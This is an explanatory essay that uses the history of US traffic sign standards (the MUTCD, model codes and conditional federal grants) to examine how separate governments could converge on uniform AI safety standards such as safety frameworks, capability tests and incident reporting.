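# Conditional funding, model codes and voluntary manuals as routes to uniform AI safety standards

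## Standards, jurisdictions and the ways rules are made to agree

States, counties and cities run most American roads, and each can make rules for its own streets, yet signs and signals look much the same across the country. This uniformity developed over several decades through a national manual that began as voluntary advice, model traffic laws that state legislatures could copy, and conditions on federal highway money. Several US states have now passed laws on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and other countries have their own rules, but AI companies sell the same systems in all of these places. AI therefore raises the problem that roads did, of how separate governments can arrive at the same safety rules.

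A *jurisdiction* is a government with authority to make rules for its territory, such as a city, a state or a country. When jurisdictions set different rules for the same activity, the result is a *patchwork*, and *harmonization* means bringing those rules into agreement. Some people accept a patchwork because states can try out ideas that a national legislature would never pass. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, want states to try out such ideas. They also want states to work toward harmonization at the same time, because every extra set of rules adds to what developers must do to comply.

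### Standards and laws

A *technical safety standard* is a written specification of what a product, sign, test or procedure must be like. It may or may not have legal force. A law is passed by a legislature and always has legal force, so people who break it can end up in court. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, calls documents "standards" when compliance is voluntary and "technical regulations" when it is compulsory.

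The stop sign shows the difference. The Maryland State Highway Administration's *R1-1*, a one-page drawing, specifies white letters on a red background, both of which reflect headlights back toward the driver. A 30-inch sign has ten-inch letters and a border three-quarters of an inch wide. The shape comes from the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (MUTCD), the US national standard for road signs, signals and markings. The Federal Highway Administration's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) reserves the octagon for stop signs and recommends that road agencies not mount another sign on the back that would hide the outline. Stop signs were yellow with black letters until 1954, according to the University of Vermont. They changed to red, according to Moeur's *Manual of Traffic Signs*, because sign makers finally had a red coating that did not fade and because red matched the traffic light.

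A driver's duty to stop at a stop sign comes from state law, and the Federal Highway Administration only recommends that states enact one. The specification for the sign itself is a separate document. A government can link the two kinds of document by citing a published standard in a law or regulation, which lawyers call *incorporation by reference*. The MUTCD has legal force because a federal regulation cites it as the national standard for streets open to public travel, whoever owns them.

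Several AI safety practices could be standardized in the same way. Most of them concern *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Laws usually identify these companies by computing power and revenue. A *safety framework* is a frontier developer's published account of how it tests for severe risks and what it does about them. A standard for frameworks would fix which risks the company must cover and how often it must revise the document. A test for dangerous capabilities checks, usually before release, whether a model could do serious harm if misused, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. A standard for these tests would have to settle the tasks, how much help testers give the model, and what score counts as worrying. In an incident report, a company informs an authority that something has gone wrong. A reporting standard would define what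 counts as an incident, name the recipient and set a deadline. In an independent audit, an outsider checks whether the company did what it promised in its framework.

Bommasani and colleagues discuss all four. When they wrote in June 2025, Illinois and New York were considering bills that combined published safety protocols with annual outside audits, and both states have since enacted frontier AI laws. They also found that the industry had not settled on norms for what to disclose, and that there was no rigorous science of evaluating AI models. A Maryland sign shop can use a ruler and a color sample to check a stop sign against a standard drawing, but no comparable specification existed for dangerous-capability tests.

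### What "the same rule" can mean

Two jurisdictions may have the same rule word for word. They may also interpret it the same way in practice, so that the same facts lead to the same result, and enforce it alike, so that people who break it run a similar risk of a similar penalty. People who call for uniform rules often don't say which of these they want, which matters because a rule can be uniform in one way and not the others.

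The written rule for stop signs is about as uniform as any in America. Every state has adopted the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD) in some form, and the sign's shape, color and wording hardly vary.

A stop sign tells drivers everywhere to come to a full stop, but the Federal Highway Administration leaves much of the decision about where to put one to engineering judgment. An engineer should consider a stop sign on the minor road when, for instance, a four-way crossing has had three or more crashes in a year that the sign might have prevented. At five such crashes, stop signs on every approach become an option, but meeting the criterion "shall not in itself require" them. Two identical crossings on either side of a county line can therefore have different signs and both follow the rules.

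Enforcement is not uniform. The federal specification fixes the exact shade of a stop sign, but states and towns decide how many officers watch the corner, what a ticket costs and whether a judge will dismiss it. One town may post an officer by the school every morning, while police in the next may not have ticketed a rolling stop in years. Local drivers learn to treat identical signs differently.

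The same gap could open under an AI law. Suppose two states pass identical laws requiring frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. One state's attorney general reads "follow" strictly and hires engineers to check compliance, while the other's has no engineers and opens no cases. Despite the harmonized text, compliance would be close to voluntary in the second state.

### Routes to agreement

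Three routes leave the decision with each jurisdiction. One is the *voluntary manual*, a published technical standard that anyone may follow and no one is penalized for ignoring. For example, a county might copy a manual's design for a red octagonal stop sign because drivers already know the sign and the supplier already stocks it. The Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD) began this way in the 1930s, long before it became a federal rule.

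A *model code* is a complete draft law written for many legislatures to pass. It has no legal force until a legislature passes it. The Uniform Vehicle Code, for example, is a model code for American traffic law. A legislature can adopt its duty to obey stop signs as written, edit the wording, or ignore the code altogether. The Federal Highway Administration describes the code's rules of the road as recommendations that are "not independently legally enforceable".

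A *conditional grant* is money that a higher government offers a lower one on terms the recipient must meet to receive or keep it. For example, if federal money helps to rebuild a road, every stop sign along it must match the current national manual before the road reopens. The lower government can refuse the grant, though refusing gets harder as the sum gets larger. In 2025 and 2026, federal officials tried to influence state AI laws by attaching conditions to money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal program for internet access.

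The alternative is direct federal law, in which Congress itself makes the rule for people and companies. It could forbid manufacturers to sell stop signs that aren't octagonal across state lines, and that law would override a state statute requiring round ones. Overriding state law in this way is called *preemption*. How much state law is preempted depends on whether Congress sets a *floor*, which is a federal minimum that states may exceed, or a *ceiling*, which is a federal rule that they may not. If 30 inches were the floor for stop signs, a state could require 36, unless 30 inches were also the ceiling.

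### What Congress may and may not order

American federalism creates a legal reason to use indirect routes to uniform standards. The Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and reserves the rest of lawmaking to the states, which therefore hold the general power to regulate daily life, including traffic. Congress can regulate commerce between the states, which covers much of what an AI company does, but it cannot give orders to state governments. Lawyers call this limit the *anticommandeering* rule.

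The U.S. Supreme Court stated the rule against commandeering clearly in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). A 1992 federal act had barred states from authorizing sports betting. New Jersey passed a law in 2012 allowing it at casinos and racetracks, lost in the lower federal courts, and tried again in 2014 by repealing parts of its old ban. The sports leagues sued both times, arguing that the act did not commandeer states because it only told them what they could not do. Justice Alito, writing for the Court, called the difference between compelling a state to legislate and forbidding it to legislate "empty", because Congress would be dictating to a legislature either way. Six other justices joined him in that central holding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* (2018).

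The justices also gave two practical reasons. When a state regulates on Congress's orders, voters cannot easily tell whom to blame for the results. And if Congress can conscript states, it need not weigh the costs of its programs, because the states pay them. Both reasons would apply to a federal command that states adopt and police an AI safety standard. In 1997 the Court had already struck down a federal requirement that local police run background checks on handgun buyers, and an order that state officials inspect AI companies' safety frameworks would look much the same. The rule remains in force. According to *Anticommandeering & Indian Affairs Legislation* (2025), the Court has applied it in cases on interstate commerce, the most natural basis for a federal AI statute, and more recently in *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), which concerned Indian affairs.

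Congress cannot order state legislatures to pass or repeal laws, but it has two lawful ways to get the same result. One is to regulate private actors directly, which preempts conflicting state law. Under *Murphy*, the federal provision must rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress, and it must regulate private actors rather than states. The betting act failed because it gave gambling businesses no federal rights and placed no federal restrictions on them. A federal ban on state AI laws that gave developers no rights and placed no duties on them would face the same objection.

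Congress can also offer states money with conditions attached. Much of the law depends on the fact that a state can refuse a grant but not an order. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* explains that, among other limits, Congress must give clear notice of the terms, the conditions must relate to the purpose of the money, and the offer must not be coercive.

### Measuring convergence

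The usual measures of whether rules are converging are the share of jurisdictions that have adopted a standard, the number of places where they deviate from it, and the years that adoption took. The latest MUTCD is a convenient case for testing these measures. The Federal Highway Administration published the 11th edition on December 19, 2023, and it took effect on January 18, 2024. States then had two years to adopt it or to bring their own manuals into what federal regulations call "substantial conformance".

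The share of states that have adopted the MUTCD depends on what counts as adoption. Kittelson's *State MUTCD Adoption* (2026) lists what each state had adopted or intended to adopt as of June 4, 2026. On that list, 21 states take the national manual unaltered, 19 add a state supplement and 10 publish their own manual. The adoption rate is therefore 100% if every form counts and 42% if only the unaltered manual does.

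Deviations are easiest to count where a state marks them, as the Indiana Department of Transportation does in its *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* by printing everything specific to Indiana in blue type. But a raw count treats a local note on sign placement the same as a change that alters the street, and one change of the second kind probably matters more than a page of local notes. Texas made such a change in November 2025, when it added a provision meant to prohibit crosswalk art. NACTO's *The 11th edition of the MUTCD, two years later*, an account by an association that works with city transportation departments, describes the provision as a last-minute addition that never went out for public comment and that no other state's manual matches.

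Time is the hardest of the three to measure. States had until January 18, 2026, to adopt the new edition, yet some were still finalizing their versions in June. By then the text had already changed, because the Federal Highway Administration had put a first revision into effect on March 5. Making the streets uniform takes longer than making the text uniform. An agency may leave an outdated sign standing until it wears out or is due for replacement in a program of upgrades, and for a handful of changes the federal deadline does not fall until 2029 or 2034.

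The figures are poor even here, with one manual and a federal reviewer. The Federal Highway Administration's *MUTCDs & Traffic Control Devices Information by State* explains that 52 federal division offices do the reviewing. NACTO objects that these offices, unlike the headquarters staff who write the manual, may judge similar departures differently, and that the public cannot find out which states have passed. All of these measures also track only the text of rules. Measuring whether enforcement is converging would require counting inspections, tickets or fines, which neither Kittelson nor NACTO attempts.

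## How American road signs and signals became uniform, and how long it took

American highway officials agreed on the stop sign's shape in 1923 and on its red color in 1954. The federal government made one manual the standard for every public road in 1971, and some states were still finalizing their versions of the manual's latest edition in June 2026. For most of that time, the people who wrote the standards could not make anyone follow them.

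### Roads before a common plan

In the 1910s American roads had whatever signs automobile clubs, towns and state highway departments chose to put up. Hawkins's article series *Evolution of the MUTCD* (1992) traces the first center line to Michigan in 1911 and the first stop sign to Detroit in 1915. Detroit also had the first three-color traffic signal, in 1920. The lack of coordination mattered little while traffic was light and slow, but after the First World War trucking grew into a serious business and more people drove far from home.

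In the fall of 1922 W. F. Rosenwald of Minnesota, J. T. Donaghey of Wisconsin and A. H. Hinkle of Indiana toured several states to look for a common system of signs. They reported to the Mississippi Valley Association of State Highway Departments, which agreed at its 1923 meeting that a sign's shape would indicate the kind of danger. Circles would mark railroad crossings, octagons would mark stops, diamonds would mark ordinary hazards, and squares would mark places that were dangerous only at times. Rectangles would carry regulations and directions. Cutting circles and octagons out of sheet metal wastes the most material, so the association reserved them for the most dangerous places, which were also the rarest. It chose 24 inches as the standard size because the machines that embossed the signs could not make larger ones.

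The association could only recommend its plan, which called for black letters on a white background. Minnesota soon published what was probably the first state sign manual, which kept the agreed shapes but used a yellow background.

In 1924 two national bodies disagreed about whether road signs should use red. The American Association of State Highway Officials (AASHO) adopted the Mississippi Valley shapes and chose black on yellow for warning signs. It rejected red and green because signs then had no lighting or reflectors, and drivers could not make out those colors by headlight. That December Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, convened the first National Conference on Street and Highway Safety in Washington, and its engineering committee recommended white letters on red for stop signs. AASHO had the better case at the time, since drivers also need to see stop signs at night.

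### Two manuals, then one

AASHO's 1924 meeting also led to a Joint Board on Interstate Highways, which met from April 1925 to choose, number and mark a national network of routes. The board tabulated the shape, color, lettering and wording of signs already in use in several parts of the country. In November 1925 the secretary of agriculture, whose department then housed the federal Bureau of Public Roads, accepted the board's recommendations, but the states still owned the roads and bought the signs. AASHO published the recommendations in January 1927 as a manual that covered only signs on rural highways.

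The cities' manual came out of Hoover's conference. The American Engineering Council surveyed signs, signals and markings in more than 100 cities in 35 states and submitted a draft in early 1929, which some towns adopted at once. The conference accepted a revised version in May 1930. It was the first national standard for traffic signals and painted lines, and its rules for signs differed from the rural manual's in only three ways. It allowed 18-inch signs, gave the stop sign red letters on yellow instead of black on yellow, and included the X-shaped crossbuck for railroad crossings.

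Three differences between the rural and urban manuals mattered because state highways run through towns. A driver could see a large stop sign with black letters in the country and a small one with red letters a few miles later. A rural engineer who wanted to paint a no-passing line had no national standard to follow, because only the urban manual covered markings. Different organizations issued the manuals, so neither organization could fix the conflict alone.

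AASHO and the safety conference passed resolutions in June and September 1931 to set up a joint committee, which first met on March 24, 1932, according to AASHO's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices for Streets and Highways* (1937). The committee had seven members from AASHO and eight from the safety conference, according to its successor, the National Committee on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (NCUTCD, 2022). The members included people from the American Automobile Association, the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company and the Pennsylvania Railroad.

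At first the work seemed to be mainly editing. Hawkins reports that the only points in serious dispute were the color code, the use of signs at night and the smaller sizes for urban signs. The members decided to test these before writing anything, and the Bureau of Public Roads ran trials of different color combinations. Black on yellow was much easier to see by day than black on white or white on black, and signs without reflectors were inadequate at night.

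The committee finished a draft in 1934 and the first MUTCD in 1935. AASHO and the safety conference approved it, and in November it became an American Standard, which was still voluntary. The secretary of agriculture also approved it, except for the section on traffic islands. The committee allowed both versions of the stop sign, with black letters as the norm and red as an alternative.

Going from the first common recommendation to a single manual took 12 years, from 1923 to 1935. Merging two documents that already agreed on nearly everything took more than three of those years.

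### Fewer permitted alternatives

The joint committee revised the manual in 1939 and published a war emergency edition in November 1942. Because metal was scarce and cities needed rules for blackouts, the members had to decide which standards mattered most and how to keep them up with substitute materials. Hawkins notes that, with the war nearly over, engineers saw that the wartime limits on signs and signals had given them a "once-in-a-lifetime opportunity" to put a new manual into use quickly. The committee started work in 1944, and the federal Public Roads Administration published the new edition in August 1948. It required all regulatory and warning signs to be reflective or lit.

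Much of the convergence happened in two steps: a committee that could not get agreement wrote both practices into the manual, and a later committee removed one of them. The 1948 committee had more trouble with painted lines than with signs. AASHO had adopted its own standard for center lines in 1940, and the committee had to poll the state highway departments twice to settle the matter. It recommended yellow for the line that forbids passing but continued to permit white. The 1961 edition removed the white alternative, and the 1971 edition made yellow the color for every line between opposing streams of traffic. Other devices, such as guide signs, followed the same pattern. The committee introduced white-on-green guide signs in 1961 and made them standard in 1971, but still permitted black on white on ordinary roads. By 1978 that option was gone.

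A September 1954 revision of the national manual changed the stop sign from yellow to white on red, 30 years after a national recommendation for those colors. Conferences had not settled the argument over color, but better materials did. Highway officials had objected to red in 1924 because signs had no lighting or reflectors. Since 1948 the manual had required one or the other on every stop sign, and by 1954 sign makers had a red finish that did not fade. The committee also wanted to eliminate the many panel designs that agencies had added to the middle of yellow signs to make them readable at night. The revision made 47 changes in all, including a ban on secondary messages on stop signs, which had been common.

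The revision also introduced the yield sign. Its designers had been leaning toward a keystone shape, but the committee chose the triangle that Europeans already used. Hawkins thinks this was probably the manual's first concession to international uniformity.

Uniformity also declined in these years. The interstate highways needed larger signs than the manual provided, so AASHO published a separate interstate manual in 1958 and kept updating it until 1970. The country had two manuals again for 13 years, until the 1971 edition of the main manual absorbed the interstate one.

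### How the manual acquired federal force

Until 1961 the manual had legal force only where states and cities adopted it. Minnesota, for example, adopted its first version in 1939 under a 1937 state traffic law. In June 1961 the Bureau of Public Roads published a new edition and required every traffic control device on federal-aid highways to conform to it. Hawkins calls this the first link between the manual and federal highway money. According to NCUTCD, the secretary of commerce adopted the manual as the standard for those roads under a section of the federal highway code. Most local streets were not federal-aid highways, so cities could still choose their own traffic control devices there, subject to state law.

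In the Highway Safety Act of 1966, Congress told the secretary to issue uniform standards for state highway safety programs, including traffic control, and backed them with a threat to withhold highway money. One of the first standards, issued in 1967, called for traffic control devices on all streets and highways to meet standards that the Federal Highway Administration had issued or endorsed. In 1971 the agency approved a new Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD) as the national standard for all roads open to public travel.

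The Federal Highway Administration took over responsibility for the manual at the same time. The committee submitted a complete rewrite in May 1970, and the agency made some changes of its own and published the result in October 1971. The committee became an official advisory body, but the Carter administration later cut back on advisory committees, and the agency ended its sponsorship in June 1979. The members re-formed as an independent organization, which first met in January 1980.

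The single manual thus gained federal force after 26 years on federal-aid highways and after 36 years on all public roads. But state and local officials were free to ignore it for less than 36 years. Walter Stout, a traffic engineer in Fort Wayne, Indiana, described the 1971 edition to local officials in *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices - Signs*. By then, he wrote, nearly every state required by statute that state and local signs follow a state manual in substantial conformance with the national one. The Uniform Vehicle Code contained such a clause for legislatures to copy. Stout gives no dates for the statutes, so some may have been responses to the 1966 act. Even so, the federal government was at least partly making compulsory what most states had already written into law.

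### How the manual changes now

The National Committee on Uniform Traffic Control Devices proposes changes, and the Federal Highway Administration decides on them. The committee's 41 voting members come from organizations of state highway officials, city and county engineers, police chiefs, railroads, motorists, cyclists and others. A technical committee drafts a change, gives the sponsoring organizations at least 60 days to comment, then revises the draft and brings it to the voting members. At the January 2026 meeting, the voting members approved eight items, rejected two, including a different font for explanatory text, and postponed one (Boudreau 2026, *Chair's Message*).

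Approved items go to the federal agency, which may adopt, alter or ignore them. Anyone else can also send the agency requests, and it draws on experiments in which road agencies try new devices with federal permission. A substantive change then needs a published proposal, a period for public comment and a final rule.

Orange pavement markings for work zones show how long this takes. NCUTCD sent a proposal to its sponsors in February 2026, and the voting members approved it in June. Federal law requires an update of the manual every four years, and NACTO gives the next due date as December 2027. If the agency meets that date and accepts the proposal, states will have until about the start of 2030 to adopt it. The committee also proposed an interim approval, which would let road agencies use the markings sooner.

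Even uncontroversial corrections are slow. The Federal Highway Administration acknowledged errors in the 11th edition in early 2024 and corrected most of them on March 5, 2026. The revision needed no public comment because it changed no content, the agency told Boudreau and his colleagues. It still started a new two-year adoption period, according to Kong's (2026) report for California's traffic control committee, *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD) 11th Edition Revision 1 Release*. States therefore have until March 2028 to adopt corrections to an edition that is due to be replaced in December 2027.

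### Adoption by the states

Whichever form a state's version takes, it must be in "substantial conformance" with the national manual. The meaning of that phrase depends on the kinds of statement in the manual. According to Kittelson's *How was the MUTCD Developed?*, the manual's writers have labeled each kind since the 2000 edition. A Standard is mandatory and uses "shall", Guidance is a recommendation and uses "should", an Option is a permission and uses "may", and Support is explanation.

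Under the federal regulation, a state's text must include every Standard in the national manual. It must also include the Guidance, unless the state can justify an omission by engineering judgment, a documented study or a conflicting state law. It may not contradict the Standards or the Guidance. A state may be stricter, for example by changing a "should" to a "shall", so the national manual mostly sets a minimum. Federal reviewers can excuse a departure from a Standard if a state law from before January 2007 requires it and they see no safety problem.

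In *Happy 11th Edition Adoption Deadline Day* (2026), Richard Moeur, NCUTCD's executive secretary, wrote that the Federal Highway Administration had narrowed what it would accept from states, and that many devices and practices peculiar to one state would lose approval. The remaining route to an exception is Congress, which has occasionally legislated on single places. The agency's *Appendix A1. Congressional Legislation* reproduces a 1995 act under which the red, white and blue center line on the main street of Bristol, Rhode Island, "shall be deemed to comply".

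The number of states that met the January 18, 2026 deadline for adopting the 11th edition is not public. The Federal Highway Administration had said it would update its page on state adoption after the deadline, but in July 2026 the page still had the map for the 2009 edition. According to the NCUTCD (2026) meeting summary, an agency official told members ten days before the deadline that all states seemed to be making good progress, that the agency would work with any late states, and that financial penalties were unlikely.

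The states that published dates finished close to the deadline. Minnesota adopted its version in October 2025. The Texas Transportation Commission voted in November for a manual that took effect on the day of the deadline, according to TxDOT's *Texas Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices Compliance*. Pennsylvania's transportation department dates its final notice to January 17, one day early. Kittelson still listed some states as finalizing their documents in June, so probably most states were on time or nearly so and a minority were months late.

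The Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Minnesota Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* gives adoption dates back to 1939. They show how long the state took to adopt new national text over nearly the whole history of the national manual. The table lists selected editions.

| National text | Minnesota's next edition | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| November 1935 | April 1939 | 3 years 5 months |
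| August 1948 | March 1949 | 7 months |
| September 1954 | May 1956 | 1 year 8 months |
| June 1961 | February 1962 | 8 months |
| October 1971 | December 1973 | 2 years 2 months |
| September 1978 | April 1986 | 7 years 7 months |
| December 2009 | December 2011 | 2 years |
| December 2023 | October 2025 | 1 year 10 months |

Minnesota did not adopt new editions of the manual faster once it became compulsory. Its two quickest adoptions came before 1966, and its slowest came after 1971. The 1978 figure overstates the delay, because that year's national edition only compiled changes the agency had already approved. The 1971 edition was a complete rewrite and harder to absorb than earlier ones. The last two gaps are close to the two years that federal regulations now allow, so the deadline seems to set the pace. One state is a small sample, but few others publish such a complete list.

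### From a new rule to a new sign

The longest delay is the last one, between a change in the manual and a change at the roadside. The best example is the rule on how visible signs must be at night, because Congress itself ordered it.

Modern signs are *retroreflective*, meaning they send light from a car's headlights back toward the car. The surface wears out over the years, so a sign that looks fine at noon can be nearly unreadable at night. In October 1992 Congress told the secretary of transportation to add a minimum level of retroreflectivity to the manual for signs and pavement markings on all roads open to public travel. The Federal Highway Administration proposed a rule for signs in 2004, revised the proposal in 2006 and issued the final rule in December 2007, 15 years after the order.

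The rule gives minimum values in candelas per lux per square meter, a measure of how much of the arriving light a sign sends back. On a stop sign, the white must reach 35 and the red 7, and the white must be at least three times as bright as the red. The ratio matters because red lets more light through from the white material behind it as it fades. A stop sign that measures 60 for white and 25 for red meets both minimums but fails because its ratio is only 2.4.

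Road agencies originally had until January 2012 to set up a method for keeping their signs above the minimum reflectivity. They could inspect signs at night, measure them with an instrument, or replace them at a set age. They then had until 2015 to replace most signs that fell short, and until 2018 to replace street name signs and overhead guide signs. Local governments complained about the cost. In May 2012 the Federal Highway Administration eliminated the compliance dates for 46 items in the manual, including eight dates that had already passed. It revised four other dates and kept eight that it considered critical to safety. It dropped the 2015 and 2018 replacement deadlines. Agencies still had to have a method by June 2014, but only for regulatory and warning signs.

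It therefore took almost 22 years from the order for road agencies to come under a working duty, and there is no date by which all signs must be bright. An agency complies with the rule if it uses a suitable method, even when some of its signs are below the minimum on a given night. That is sensible, since no county can check every sign every day, but it means that an unknown number of signs can be dim even under full legal compliance.

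Pavement markings took longer still. The same sentence of the 1992 act covered them, but the agency did not issue its rule until August 2022, nearly 30 years later. Road agencies had until September 2026 to adopt a method for maintaining the markings.

### Compliance and crashes

The best recent evidence on compliance comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Almost all the traffic engineers and other practitioners interviewed for GAO's *Traffic Control Devices Manual* (2026) regarded the federal manual as the authoritative source, and almost all had rarely or never deviated from it. Many mentioned the risk of a lawsuit if a crash happened where they had departed from it. The interviews are good evidence about professional habits but weaker evidence about signs, because the interviewees were a selected group describing their own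 conduct, and an engineer who never knowingly deviates may still be responsible for hundreds of faded or outdated signs. The federal review of state manuals does not fill this gap, since the reviewers compare documents rather than inspect signs.

Older evidence suggests that engineers sometimes did not know what the current standard was. By the end of 1977, the Federal Highway Administration had issued eight volumes of rulings on the 1971 manual, with more than 100 changes, and Hawkins cites an estimate that only a fifth of the manual's owners received them all. The agency then switched to a loose-leaf edition so that owners could swap in new pages. It distributed more than 85,000 copies, but the updating service had fewer than 20,000 subscribers. Many engineers must have been following an old version of the manual without knowing it.

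Evidence that uniformity reduced crashes is thin. GAO gives the usual argument that uniform devices make roads safer by reducing confusion. It is plausible that drivers react faster to familiar signs, but nobody seems to have measured the size of any such effect on crashes. The Bureau of Public Roads trials behind the 1935 manual measured how well people could see signs and how long traffic waited at signals, not crashes.

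Long-run death rates don't show how much uniform signs affected safety either. American road deaths fell from about 24 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1921 to about 4.5 in 1971, while signs were converging. Over the same years, cars got better brakes and stronger bodies, engineers built divided highways, and drivers and hospitals gained experience. The states also converged at roughly the same time, so no group of states kept its own signs long enough to serve as a comparison. The manual's history is consistent with either a large or a small effect.

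## Voluntary manuals: why anyone follows a standard that nobody enforces

Road agencies copied the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD) for decades while they were still free to ignore it. Some AI standards, but probably not all, could spread the same way.

### What makes a manual voluntary

A voluntary manual carries no penalty. An agency issues a regulation under powers a legislature gave it, and people who break the regulation face a penalty whether or not they agreed to it. A law or regulation can also incorporate a manual by reference, which adds a penalty without changing the manual's text. A reader therefore cannot tell from the text alone whether a manual binds anyone.

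Under federal rules, an agency that cites an outside standard adopts only the edition it names, so a later revision has no legal force until the agency updates the citation. A state legislature may instead cite "the most recent version" of a document. Whoever revises the document can then change what the law requires without a legislative vote.

### Standards that enforce themselves

Two hypothetical neighboring states, West and East, each have to choose between sign designs A and B. Drivers cross the border every day, so each state gains 2 points if the designs match and nothing if they differ. The first number in each cell is West's gain and the second is East's.

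| | East picks A | East picks B |
|---|---|---|
| West picks A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| West picks B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both states use A, or both use B, a state that switches alone loses 2 points, so neither has a reason to switch. Once the states reach an agreement, it needs no enforcement, and the only difficulty is reaching it.

Suppose West thinks there is a probability *p* that East will pick A. West then expects 2*p* points from A and 2(1 − *p*) from B, so A is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. A manual that recommends A helps by raising *p*. Each state has reason to follow the manual if it thinks the other probably will, even without proof that A is the better design.

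Old signs make agreement harder. If West already has B signs and replacing them costs 1 point, switching to A is worth 2*p* − 1, and West should switch only if *p* is above three quarters. This is one reason to let old signs wear out before replacing them, since a state that has to buy a new sign anyway pays almost nothing extra for the new design.

States may also disagree about which design is better, as highway officials and Herbert Hoover's safety conference did over red stop signs in 1924. Each side would still rather accept the other's design than have signs that don't match, so although the argument can last for years, the loser has no reason to cheat once it is settled.

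Now suppose the two states are choosing between a strict and a lax safety rule for AI companies. Each state that adopts the strict rule makes both states 2 points safer, because the companies sell the same systems in both. But a strict state next to a lax one loses 3 points of investment to its neighbor.

| | East is strict | East is lax |
|---|---|---|
| West is strict | 4, 4 | −1, 5 |
| West is lax | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

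West is better off with the lax rule whatever East does. It gets 5 points instead of 4 if East is strict, and 0 instead of −1 if East is lax. East is in the same position, so both choose the lax rule and get 0, although both would have got 4 under the strict rule. A manual that recommends the strict rule doesn't change these payoffs. West would gain by ignoring it even if it were certain that East would follow it.

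A grant worth more than 1 point to each strict state would make the strict rule the better choice for both, and a federal law could take the lax option away. The result also depends on how much investment moves. If a strict state lost only 1 point to a lax neighbor, both states would do best with the strict rule and would hardly need a manual. In this example, the strict rule is no longer the better choice once the loss exceeds 2 points. The table assumes that AI companies would move that much investment to avoid a safety rule, but only evidence can show whether they would.

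Companies can face the same problem as states. A developer that delays a product to run extra safety tests may lose customers to a rival that does not.

### Which AI standards are which

Report formats, definitions and test procedures mostly pose the matching problem. If two states want the same facts about an AI accident on different forms, the company has to fill in both, and officials cannot easily pool the results. No state gains anything from having its own form. Likewise, scores from different tests cannot be compared. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, announced a shared test in July 2026. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation will provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas.

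Setting an acceptable level of risk is an investment problem. Someone has to decide what score on a biological weapons test should stop a release, how long a company must wait while outsiders examine a model, and how much it must spend to protect the model from theft. Stricter requirements cost the company, and perhaps its home state, money, while much of the benefit goes to people elsewhere.

Many documents combine matters of convention, such as vocabulary and formatting, with choices that affect companies' costs. The definition of a frontier developer decides which companies have to pay for compliance, and a company needs more staff to meet a short deadline for incident reports. A state that wanted to favor a local company could narrow the definitions without changing the safety requirements. A voluntary manual could probably get every state to count computing power in the same way, but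 it would have more trouble getting them to agree on the threshold.

### The NIST framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 but has no power to fine anyone for ignoring it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026), a paper on the identities that AI systems use to log in to other systems, calls the framework the de facto operational standard for AI governance in the United States.

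The framework divides the work into four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and divides these into 72 smaller outcomes. A hospital that wants software to sort X-rays by urgency might apply it as follows. Under Govern, it names the people responsible and adds the software to an inventory of its AI systems. Under Map, it records what the software is for, which patients it could harm and how much risk the hospital will tolerate. Under Measure, it chooses tests and checks the error rates on its own patients. Under Manage, it ranks the risks it has found, decides whether to use the software and makes sure someone can switch it off.

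Two hospitals could complete all of these steps and reach opposite decisions about the same product. NIST's framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which it leaves to each organization and the laws that apply to it. The framework therefore supplies a common vocabulary and order of work, where the matching problem arises, but doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Leaving that question open probably made the framework easier to accept. But a customer who hears that a company follows NIST learns something about how the company makes decisions and little about how safe its products are.

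In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. It applies the same four functions to 12 risks, which range from help with chemical and biological weapons to confident false statements, and lists just over 200 suggested actions. These are more specific than the framework, but an organization still chooses which to take.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

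The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute, is part of NIST. *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes CAISI as the government's main point of contact for companies on testing and joint research.

CAISI started its AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026. Agents are AI systems that act on their own, for example by writing code or shopping. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three lines of work: helping industry develop standards and leading in international standards bodies, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agents' security and identity. CAISI and its sister laboratory took written comments on security until March 9 and on identity until April 2, and planned listening sessions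 starting in April. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST staff will use these sessions and an analysis of gaps to write voluntary guidelines, which are meant to inform industry's own standards.

Companies often follow a voluntary standard because their systems have to work together. When one company's agent visits another company's website, both sides need the same method of proving who the agent belongs to. Companies that want the sale have a reason to adopt whatever method the others use. They have less reason to follow a voluntary security standard, because an insecure agent can harm people who never chose to use it, and its maker may not bear the consequences.

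CAISI is less stable than the task requires. It lost one director within days of hiring him in April 2026, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that it has stopped publishing its research and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the AP that CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians will soften its findings, while others think that it could gain prominence and perhaps money.

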